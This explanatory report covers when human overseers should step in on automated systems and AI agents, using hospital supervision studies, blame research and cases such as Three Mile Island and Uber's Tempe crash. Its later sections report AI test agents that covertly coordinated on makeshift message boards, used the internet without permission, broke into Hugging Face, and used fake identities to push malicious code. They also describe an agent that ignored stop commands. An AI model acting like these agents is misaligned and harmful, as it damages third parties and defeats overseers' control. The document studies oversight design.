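Much of what supervisors do falls between leaving a trainee alone and taking over. Researchers in Canada observed 88 members of 12 hospital teaching teams for 216 hours, in emergency departments and general medical wards. They also interviewed 65 people: 12 senior doctors, 28 trainees, 17 medical students and eight nurses. Their model of "clinical oversight" has three kinds of checking, followed by a point at which the supervisor stops checking and starts treating the patient:

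- *Routine oversight* is monitoring planned in advance, such as going through every patient with the trainee each morning.
- *Responsive oversight* is a double-check or closer involvement after something has raised a concern.
- *Backstage oversight* is checking that the trainee doesn't directly know about, such as reading the test results alone.
- *Direct patient care* begins when the situation exceeds the trainee's competence and the supervisor does the work.

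Only direct care is clearly an override. The supervisor takes over because this case is too hard for this trainee, who may not have made any mistake yet. The responsive check lets the supervisor learn more before deciding, just as the engineer could count the rows in the new table before killing the migration. A backstage check might avoid the resentment that open control can cause, but a trainee can't learn from a correction they never hear about.

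The researchers interviewed supervisors and also watched them work, so the model doesn't depend entirely on what people say they do. It describes how doctors supervise but doesn't measure whether they took over at the right time.

That time also depends on how well the supervisor knows the trainee. Noble, Hilder and colleagues (2023), in *Supervisory knowing in practice across medical specialities*, interviewed 19 supervisors at an Australian hospital: eight in emergency medicine, six in internal medicine and five in surgery. All three groups assessed what trainees were ready for and chose tasks accordingly, but how they did this varied with their specialty, the situation and their own preferences. In internal medicine and surgery, a supervisor typically worked with the same trainees for five to 12 weeks. A supervisor who has weeks with a trainee can judge much better how often that trainee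 makes mistakes, and on which tasks.

Trainees also influence how much freedom they get. *Trainee Autonomy and Supervision in the Modern Clinical Learning Environment* (Conner, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that trainees and senior doctors in focus groups agreed that a trainee who knew their own limits and admitted uncertainty earned more independence. Admitting uncertainty is the human version of an agent-initiated pause. A supervisor can safely leave someone alone for longer if that person is likely to ask for help.

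### Why new supervisors step in more

New supervisors tend to keep more of the work for themselves. Roten, Baumgartner and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in the transition from resident to attending physician*, spoke to 35 clinicians from 12 Swiss hospitals: 16 senior doctors, 14 trainees and five heads of department. Newly appointed senior doctors often favoured patient safety and were reluctant to delegate. One said the only way to know a task had been done was to do it personally. Senior doctors gave trainees more freedom as they gained experience. One trainee particularly valued supervisors who could say, "I would probably have done it differently now, but it still works."

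Senior doctors and trainees in Conner and colleagues' focus groups likewise described junior supervisors as more "hands-on". Some thought this came from anxiety or uncertainty about the medicine. Many of the senior doctors said they did what they believed trainees expected. They also drew on their own training, trying to repeat what had helped them and to spare trainees the distress they remembered, which most often came from too little supervision.

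Stepping in early may also be the right choice for an inexperienced supervisor. A surgeon who needs longer than an expert to repair a bleeding vessel has to take over sooner. Experienced supervisors might intervene less because they are better at rescue, because they judge trainees more accurately, or because they have become complacent. The interviews can't separate these explanations because they don't compare how patients fared under stricter and more relaxed supervisors.

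### What trainees say about too much and too little

Conner and colleagues also surveyed 76 trainees and 101 senior doctors at three San Francisco hospitals. Both groups wanted trainees to have more autonomy, though trainees wanted it more. Yet trainees rated their current autonomy higher than the senior doctors did. Backstage oversight might explain some of that gap, because senior doctors count checks that trainees never see.

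In the focus groups, which included 14 trainees and 32 senior doctors, the trainees complained mostly about overwhelming or inappropriate supervision. When a supervisor stepped in, trainees often couldn't tell whether the supervisor was worried about the patient or about the trainee, which made the intervention feel worse. Supervisors could remove that doubt by explaining why they stepped in. Earlier studies that Conner and colleagues cite found that too much oversight can make trainees feel distrusted and stop them from raising concerns on ward rounds. A supervisor who intervenes constantly may therefore hear about fewer problems.

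Too little supervision can leave trainees feeling abandoned and make their decisions worse. *Learning Out of Hours* (Thomas, 2026), a review of night and weekend work, describes interviews with seven first-year British doctors who at first found acutely ill patients overwhelming. They didn't know when to call for help and worried that others expected them to act beyond their competence. In another study in the review, 12 trainees working nights in an American children's hospital wanted to assess patients on their own first, as long as they knew they could reach a senior doctor.

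These accounts are better evidence of how supervision feels than of how much of it is safe. Fewer than half of the people Conner and colleagues approached completed the survey, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Trainees also have an interest in their own independence, and the survey did not include patients. The wider literature doesn't settle how much is safe either. Thomas cites a review of 189 publications on trainee autonomy. Only 14 specifically investigated its role in education, and many of the others reported perceptions or opinions. Yardley, Westerman and colleagues (2018), in *The do's, don't and don't knows of supporting transition*, advise hospitals to manage risk instead of avoiding it, but list the best way to balance independence with patient safety as an unknown.

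### Scientists checking AI agents

Supervisors of AI agents have less experience to draw on. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks properly. The scientists mostly run an agent and examine its work afterwards, so their experience shows more about what an overseer would need to notice than about how quickly one would react.

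In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. Its figures were within the accepted range and would have passed a check of the output. When the scientists went through its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at about the average speed. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

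Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo first looked at a plot of the left and right legs, which should move in opposite phase when a fly walks. If they don't, something has already gone wrong and there is no point in continuing the analysis. He also liked a visible cut-off on the leg's speed, counting anything below 20 as on the ground, because he could compare the labels with the curve.

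Such a plot can't reveal every mistake. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible, so an overseer would have to know to check for this particular mistake.

Passi and Singh conclude from this work and earlier research that an overseer needs four things: knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, a clear view of what it is doing, control over it, and the ability to intervene in time. They argue that developers tend to provide pause buttons and approval prompts, which are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. Showing the overseer more of the record doesn't solve this. In an earlier study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling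 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. An overseer reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read them.

Members of the laboratory also debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. Detailed instructions prevent some mistakes, but they leave the agent less discretion and take the scientist longer to write. Ryo prefers to check a few telling signs, which seems more practical than reading everything or specifying everything, at least where an expert knows what good work looks like. But this is one laboratory, and its tasks have known answers that an engineer moving a database wouldn't have.

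### Blame in a car with two drivers

An overseer who knows when to step in may still hesitate because of how others will judge the decision. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame in hypothetical stories where a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver took over and hit the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in.

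| What happened | Who made a mistake | Who received more blame |
|---|---|---|
| Human wrongly overrode machine | Human | Human |
| Machine wrongly overrode human | Machine | Machine |
| Human failed to override machine | Both | Human |
| Machine failed to override human | Both | Human |

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. A human overseer therefore gets most of the blame for a wrong override, and more blame than the machine for failing to correct its mistake. Awad and colleagues worry that juries judging this way would put too little pressure on carmakers to fix faulty systems.

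In these stories, the wrong override kills someone, but needlessly stopping a migration mostly wastes time, so the findings can't show how harshly people would judge an engineer who did that. Participants also knew exactly what each driver had done, which investigators of a real crash may take months to establish.

### Doctors who disagree with an AI

Mock-juror studies have also tested how people judge doctors who depart from an AI system's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI system recommended a drug dose and the patient came to harm. The advice was either standard or unusual, and the doctor either followed it or didn't. Participants judged a doctor more favourably for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it. Doctors who rejected unusual advice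 in favour of standard care got no similar benefit.

Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested radiologists' liability in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They gave 1,334 American adults a case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient suing the radiologist:

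| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50% | 64% |
| The AI flagged the problem, but the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |
| The same, plus how often the AI's flags are false | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged it more harshly when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI. Telling participants how many of the AI's flags were false removed that effect in the brain-bleed case but made little difference in the lung-cancer case. This information matters because a radiologist who is right to dismiss most flags will sometimes dismiss a true one.

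A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits might therefore accept flags they believe are false and send healthy patients for more tests. The experiments don't show how often doctors do this, and they cover only one kind of mistake, since every patient in the stories came to harm. A patient whose doctor correctly ignored a false flag has no reason to sue, so the doctor gets no credit in court for the needless tests avoided. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, so they may decide a case differently than they would from a short description.

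### How blame moves the threshold

An engineer who cares about blame will add it to both losses in the cost threshold, C / (C + L): the loss C from a needless override and the loss L that a needed one prevents. If N is the personal cost of blame for a needless override and M the cost of blame for failing to make a needed one, the engineer will step in when the probability of failure exceeds

(C + N) / (C + N + L + M).

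Suppose again that C is one hour and L is 200 hours, and measure blame in the hours of work the engineer would give up to avoid it. These figures for blame are invented:

| Blame for a needless override | Blame for a missed override | Engineer's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 20 | 20 | 8.7% |
| 0 | 200 | 0.25% |
| 20 | 4,000 | 0.5% |

Equal blame for both mistakes raises the threshold for overriding from a 0.5% to an 8.7% chance of disaster, because blame equivalent to 20 lost hours is large compared with the one hour that a needless override wastes but small compared with the 200 hours at stake. An engineer who sees a 5% chance of disaster would then let the agent continue, even though the company's expected loss is ten hours if the agent continues and about one hour if the engineer overrides it. Blame keeps the threshold at 0.5% only if it is proportional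 to the harm, which here means 200 times as much blame for a missed override as for a needless one.

Blame can make overseers too timid or too eager, depending on which mistakes other people can see. A manager who is annoyed by delays will raise an overseer's threshold for stepping in, while one who investigates only disasters will lower it. In hospitals, the pressure seems to favour more intervention. Conner and colleagues link closer supervision partly to senior doctors' growing accountability for patient safety, but they relied on what doctors said about their workplace, and nobody measured the doctors' thresholds before and after the change.

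### The moral crumple zone

Blame can improve an overseer's decisions only if the overseer could have prevented the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes cases in which people blame the nearest human for an automated system's failure, even though that person had little control over the system. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

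Passi and Singh see the same danger for people who use AI agents. A company may make an employee responsible for an agent's work without giving them the time to review it or a clear view of what the agent did. The employee couldn't stop a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS once it had begun. Threatening them with more blame wouldn't make a timely override possible, but it would give them a reason to stop the agent at every odd step or refuse to use it. It would also give the people who could add a delay or a separate backup less reason to do so.

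Some overseers who take the blame are not in a crumple zone. An overseer who had a clear warning, enough time and a working stop button is at least partly responsible for not using it. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. Whether that was fair depends on what the driver could have seen and done in time. Passi and Singh want organisations to decide in advance who may halt an AI agent, withdraw its credentials or require it to repeat its work, and to give those people the time and training to do so.

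## Case reports of late, premature and mistaken overrides

Investigators had the data to work out, second by second, whether Uber's safety driver could have prevented the 2018 crash. The car logged what its software detected, and cameras recorded the road and the driver's eyes.

### Tempe: a late override

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 70 km/h through Tempe, Arizona. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds:

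| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and starts a one-second delay before any braking | Looking down |
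| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The car hit and killed the pedestrian at about 63 km/h, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later. From the start, the software had discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road.

An attentive driver would probably have seen her 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of a curve. The NTSB calculated that braking hard within the next 1.9 seconds, or until about two seconds before impact, would have stopped the car in time. That estimate is cautious, because the car needed only roughly 21 metres to stop, a distance it covered in about 1.1 seconds at full speed. On either figure, a driver who looked up with one second left was too late to stop.

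Uber deliberately added the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", for cases where the software calculated that only very hard braking could prevent a crash. The delay gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real, and gave the driver time to take over. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. That was a fair concern, since a car that stops suddenly can be hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not link these collisions to false alarms.

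But the car gave the driver no signal when the delay began, so she had no way of knowing that the software was waiting for her to act. Uber expected her to spot the danger unaided and to step in only if a collision was imminent.

Removing the delay would probably not have prevented the crash. Uber had limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly it could increase braking. To avoid the crash within those limits, the software would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, almost a second before it detected the emergency. Braking as soon as it detected the emergency would only have reduced the speed of the collision, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to do that.

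The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but Uber had switched it off, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the factory system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The simulated car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions of her movements and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three.

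An earlier event on the same trip suggests how much warning the driver needed. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, close to the average in takeover experiments. If she needed three seconds again and had to take over at least two seconds before impact to make a difference, the alarm had to sound at least five seconds before impact. The software had detected an object by then but did not identify it as being in the car's path. An alarm for every object it couldn't classify would have sounded so often that drivers would soon have ignored it.

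The NTSB found that the driver had been streaming a television show and had spent 34% of her time on the road looking down. It also criticised Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier and rarely reviewed the videos of its drivers. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so the driver had little reason to expect an emergency on any one trip. After the crash, Uber phased out the delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that alerts drivers who look away for several seconds.

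### Three Mile Island: a mistaken override

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators stepped in quickly, and that was the mistake. An automatic system had correctly started emergency cooling on 28 March 1979, and they cut it back. The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate, chaired by John Kemeny, set out the sequence, which began just after 4 a.m.:

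- *First seconds.* The pumps that supply water to the steam generators stop. Pressure in the reactor rises, a relief valve opens, and the reactor shuts down. The valve should close again after about 13 seconds, but it sticks open and cooling water escapes.
- *Two minutes.* Pressure has fallen so far that emergency pumps start automatically, adding about 3,800 litres of water a minute.
- *Four and a half minutes.* An operator turns off one emergency pump and reduces the flow from the other to less than a tenth of the original total.
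- *100 minutes.* The operators turn off the last of the main circulation pumps, which have been vibrating badly.
- *Two hours and 22 minutes.* A supervisor who has recently arrived has a backup valve closed, which stops the leak.

About half the reactor core melted. The commission concluded that if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, the accident would have been "a relatively insignificant incident".

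A light on the control panel appeared to show the operators that the relief valve had closed, but it indicated only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The operators also watched the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure with a cushion of steam above the water. They had been trained never to let this tank fill completely. Steam forming elsewhere in the reactor was pushing water into the tank, but the operators took the rising level to mean that there was too much water in the system.

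Other signs pointed to a leak. Pressure kept falling, and the pipe beyond the relief valve was hot. But the operators were used to high temperatures there because a valve had been leaking for some time. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and nothing distinguished the important ones from the rest. The commission could tell which signals mattered because it already knew about the stuck valve.

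A needless override in the migration example wastes only some hours of work, but the one at Three Mile Island destroyed the reactor because it stopped a safety system. An overseer who thinks of intervention as the cautious choice can miss this difference. An engineer would make the same mistake by killing an agent that was restoring a backup because the commands looked alarming.

Reversing a mistaken override can also come too late. For about an hour and a half after the operators cut the emergency flow, restoring it would probably have saved the core, because the main circulation pumps were still pushing enough water and steam through to keep it cool. The operators didn't restore the flow in that time because the evidence that had first misled them, the light and the rising level, had not changed, and the decision was reexamined only by someone who had not made it.

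Within weeks, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told operators of similar reactors to keep the emergency pumps running for at least 20 minutes and until the water was well below its boiling point. An operator could still override the pumps, but only after checking a more reliable indicator than the level in one tank.

### China's circuit breaker: a premature override

An exchange can stop a whole market, rather than a single agent, by halting trading when prices fall quickly. China introduced such a "circuit breaker" on 1 January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

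The rule took effect on the first trading day of the year and again three days later. These times are approximate:

| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading halted | 13:12 | 9:42 |
| Trading resumed | 13:27 | 9:57 |
| Index down 7%, market closed | 13:33 | 9:59 |
| Trading time to fall the first 5% | 132 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Trading time to fall the next 2% | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |

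On 7 January, the market was open for only about 14 minutes. That night, China's securities regulator suspended the rule.

Many people blamed traders who rushed to sell before the breaker closed the market. Economists call this rush the magnet effect. An investor who might need cash that day has a reason to sell after a 6% fall if the market may close at 7%, even without new bad news. If enough people do this, their selling triggers the closure they feared. China's rules made the problem worse because only two percentage points separated the short halt from the long one. The regulator said the breaker was not the main cause of the falls, but that some investors had traded early and brought the closures on faster.

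The speed of the falls fits this explanation. The index fell about nine times as fast after the halt as before it on 4 January, and more than twice as fast on 7 January. But sell orders could have piled up during the halt even if no one feared another halt, because everyone had 15 minutes to read the same worrying news. Chinese manufacturing data were weak, the currency was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January.

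A better test would compare these days with similar days when no breaker was in force. After the suspension, the index closed about 5% down on 11 January 2016 and about 6% down on 26 January, short of the old 7% limit, which slightly supports the magnet effect. However, the index had lost more than 8% on both 27 July and 24 August 2015, before the breaker existed, so Chinese prices could fall that far without it.

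Theory supports the claim more strongly than these few days do. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors know that trading will stop at a fixed level. As prices approach that level, they become more volatile and more likely to reach it than they would be without the rule. Yet an industry working group found no significant magnet effect when US markets hit their own 7% limit four times in March 2020. The next American limit was at 13%, so traders had less reason to fear an imminent closure for the day. It is therefore plausible that traders in China rushed to sell, but two days of trading can't show how much of the fall this caused.

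It is also unclear what the halts were supposed to prevent. A drop in prices is a failure only if the new prices are wrong. The index lost about a fifth of its value over the month, mostly after the breaker was removed. The 5% halt came before anyone could tell a panic from a reasonable response to bad news. Because everyone could see the halt coming, it probably also changed the behaviour it was meant to interrupt.

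### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be solving cybersecurity problems in isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below. The 27 June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's longer technical report.

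| Date | Signal | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents using the internet without permission | The people who later lead the July response don't learn how significant this is |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, which staff trace to the message board | On-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
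| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by the agents takes down an internal service | Staff open a security incident, remove exposed credentials, rebuild the service and resume the evaluations |
| 8 July | The agents have a new message board and internet access again | None reported |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face | None reported |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual account activity | Staff begin stopping the runs |
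| 20 July | | Investigators connect the agents to the attack |

OpenAI would have had to stop the agents by about 10 July to prevent the break-in. That was 13 days after on-call staff considered stopping the evaluation and decided against it. Hugging Face had already dealt with the intrusion by 19 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent, but did not know whose agent it was.

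Once the attack began, a person following it step by step would have had little chance of stopping it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Spread evenly over three days, that is about one event every 15 seconds. Staff had days to make the earlier decisions that could have prevented the attack.

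On 5 July, staff rebuilt the service to repair an outage. This wiped the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect, and it worked as an override of sorts for a few days. But the staff left the agents free to try again. An engineer would make a similar mistake by restoring a deleted table and restarting the migration without finding out why the agent deleted it.

The decision of 27 June is harder to judge. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Suppose pausing the evaluation would have wasted 100 hours of work and a break-in would waste 10,000. Staff should have paused if they thought there was even a 1% chance that the activity would lead to a break-in. These figures are invented, but pausing a test usually wastes far less work than an attack on another company. But OpenAI does not say in its account how many similar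 alerts turned out to be harmless. If staff received several a day, pausing for each would have ended the testing programme, so they needed a way to distinguish this alert from the harmless ones.

The evidence for what OpenAI knew in May and June also comes mainly from OpenAI itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

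### The AI Security Institute's test runs

A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to stop its own agents. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of these runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person in charge of it.

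On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers from a test system. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code and declared a security incident. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the final episode to the alert that led to a stop | 11 days (8 to 19 July) | Up to 3 days (25 to 28 July) |
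| From the first known alert to stopping the runs | 22 days (27 June to 19 July) | Less than an hour |

AISI responded much faster, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Its staff saw malicious code on a public website, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff had seen agents passing messages inside the company's own systems. AISI's staff may also have been more alert because the Hugging Face attack was in the news, while OpenAI's first alert came before anyone had such an example to learn from.

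AISI stopped the agents quickly after the alert, but they had already been acting for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, since AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation live. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so internet use alone was not a warning sign. It found no evidence of real-world harm, partly because the person in charge of the software project refused the malicious code. If that person had accepted it, the same override on 28 July would have been late.

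AISI stopped all the related evaluations after finding a problem in one run. Most of the 122 runs had gone as intended, so some of the runs it stopped may have been harmless. Stopping them all was still sensible, because AISI could repeat the runs later and couldn't yet tell which others were affected. A problem in one agent also makes problems more likely in others with the same instructions and access.

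### Waymo: more questions than people could answer

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how an agent-initiated pause can fail even when the agents are cautious. Traffic lights went out across much of the city, and a number of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road, some at junctions. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams.

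An invented example shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 40 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so they can answer 80 a minute. On a normal day they receive 20 a minute and are idle most of the time. If the power cut raises this to 100 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. If the cars asked half as often, there would be 50 questions a minute and no lasting queue.

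A company that plans for the average number of questions will be unprepared for an event that affects all its agents at once. Here, the latest useful moment to step in was the last point at which someone could let the car go before it blocked the street, not a deadline for stopping it. The waiting itself caused the harm, and the cars that asked may well have been able to cross safely.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and would now give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. Waymo did not publish how often those checks had prevented a mistake, so outsiders can't tell how much the change reduces safety.

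### How common these failures are

Wang and colleagues studied 695 reported incidents. They put 60 in the category "no timely intervention" and 42 in the category for failed stops and handovers. An incident can belong to both categories, so the two figures can't be added.

| | Agent largely acts alone (242 incidents) | User involved at each contribution (453 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| No timely intervention | 54 (22%) | 6 (1%) |
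| Intervention or handoff failed | 17 (7%) | 25 (6%) |

The first row is expected because an agent that works alone can finish a harmful action before anyone looks. At one financial firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records without needing approval, and the system logged the export only afterwards. The second row shows that a stop can fail at either level of autonomy. A director at Meta watched an agent delete her email and sent it repeated commands to stop from her phone. She decided to stop it in time to save most of the mailbox, but the commands didn't work, and she lost more than 200 messages before she reached her computer and ended the process.

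The comparison between the columns is weaker than it looks because the incidents date from 2016 to 2026 and most of those with highly autonomous agents are recent. The newer systems may differ in other ways too. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of these groups. They also checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, their search missed about 230 relevant incidents in the two databases.

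Selection bias is a bigger problem. Reporters and investigators hear about a late override because something terrible has happened. If an engineer stops an agent in time, the company has a minor disruption and nobody writes about it. If the engineer stops an agent that was doing fine, often nobody finds out. Wang and colleagues excluded 52 candidate incidents because they were harmless, and the databases they searched mainly collect cases that caused harm or public controversy. None of their 12 categories covers needlessly stopping a sound agent.

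The effect on the record can be very large. Suppose overseers make 1,000 overrides in a year, with these invented chances of a public report:

| Kind of override | Number | Chance of a report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless | 800 | 0.1% | about 1 |
| Needed and in time | 150 | 2% | 3 |
| Late | 50 | 50% | 25 |

Late overrides make up 5% of the total but about 86% of the reports. Someone who read only the reports would tell overseers to step in sooner, although the overseers in this example already step in needlessly 16 times for every late override.

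The warning from a near miss can fail to reach the operators who need it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant with a reactor similar to the one at Three Mile Island. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling because the water level was rising. But the reactor was running at only 9% power, and they discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the mistake did no damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but 18 months later the warning still had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

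To learn how often overseers step in too early, a company has to record the overrides after which nothing happened. Uber's test cars did this in a simple way. For ten seconds after a driver took over, a tablet showed two icons, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for odd but harmless behaviour by the car. A company that also saves the sensor data can replay the scene in a simulator to see which takeovers were probably unnecessary.

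## How system designs and laws set the moment of intervention

A company that deploys an agent for the first time has no such records to learn from, but it still has to decide which actions the agent may take freely, which need consent, and what will make the agent stop. Governments have begun to make some of these decisions too.

### Asking only about irreversible steps

Asking about fewer steps can limit approval fatigue. If only three of the migration's 40 steps are irreversible, the company can require consent for those and let the agent take the other 37 alone.

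Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, whose authors come from companies, universities and civil society, gives three criteria for how closely an agent needs monitoring. They are the stakes, how easily someone can reverse the action, and the agent's "affordances", or reach, meaning how much its design allows it to do:

| Criterion | Closer monitoring | Lighter monitoring |
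|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Handles sensitive data, alters critical code, affects someone's health | Schedules, summarises, writes web pages |
| Reversibility | Moves money, deletes or overwrites data, sends messages | Works in a test environment |
| Reach | Chooses and combines its own tools, remembers earlier sessions | Follows a fixed workflow with set tools |

The criteria of stakes and irreversibility can conflict. Scheduling a meeting is low-stakes, but the agent has to send an invitation that nobody can unsend. An agent that asked for consent before every irreversible action would ask about every invitation, so a designer might require consent only when an action is both irreversible and serious.

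Whether an action can be reversed also depends on the setting. Partnership on AI lists overwriting data as irreversible, yet a programmer can recover an overwritten file if the project keeps earlier versions. Claude Code's auto mode relies on those earlier versions when it allows edits to project files without checking them, though this also lets harmful edits through.

A reversible mistake can become permanent later. When the agent copies only half the rows at step 9, the original table still exists, so the copy doesn't seem to need anyone's approval. The mistake becomes permanent when the agent deletes the original at step 23, so a request for consent before the deletion should show the engineer how many rows each table contains.

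### Moving the latest useful moment

Designers can give an overseer more time to intervene by delaying actions that can't be undone. Amazon's key management service, for example, holds the keys that companies use to encrypt their data. Nobody can read the data without its key, so deleting the wrong one could be disastrous. When a customer asks to delete a key, the service disables it and waits seven to 30 days before deleting it, and the customer can cancel at any point in that period. Any program that tries to use the key during the wait gets an error, which can alert the customer to a mistake while it can still be reversed.

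The migration agent could similarly rename "customers_old" instead of deleting it. If part of the website still needed the table, that part would fail within hours or days, and the engineer could change the name back.

Extra time also lets the monitor wait for more evidence before raising an alarm. In the earlier running-sum example, a ten-step limit meant a false alarm in about one of every four migrations. With a 20-step limit, the same formula gives a false alarm in about one of every 550.

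A backup can let an overseer find out whether an alarm was false. Herrmann describes a plant operator whose AI system warns that a pump is about to fail. She has a spare pump ready, so she leaves the old one running to see whether the prediction comes true. If she had replaced the pump at once, she would have learned nothing about how reliable the warnings are.

Delays have drawbacks. An agent that waits ten minutes before deleting each of 12 tables adds two hours to the job, though it could instead rename the tables as it goes and delete them all after a single wait. The company also has to store data it no longer wants, which can be a legal problem if a customer has asked it to erase their records. And a delay helps only if a person or program would notice the mistake before the delay ends.

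### Responses short of stopping

An overseer can also warn the agent, block a single action or pause the whole run. Suppose the loss from a failed migration is 200 hours of work, and that four responses reduce it as follows. All the figures are invented:

| Response | Hours lost if the run was fine | Hours lost if it was failing | Best when the chance of failure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 200 | Below 0.1% |
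| Warn the agent | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1% to 0.7% |
| Block one action | 0.5 | 40 | 0.7% to 1.6% |
| Pause and ask the engineer | 1 | 10 | 1.6% to 83% |
| Stop for good | 50 | 0 | Above 83% |

At each boundary, two neighbouring responses have the same expected loss. Pausing is best over a wide range because it wastes little if the alarm was false and prevents most of the harm if it was real. But that assumes the engineer answers promptly. If the engineer is asleep and a needless pause wastes eight hours, blocking the action is better until the chance of failure reaches 20%.

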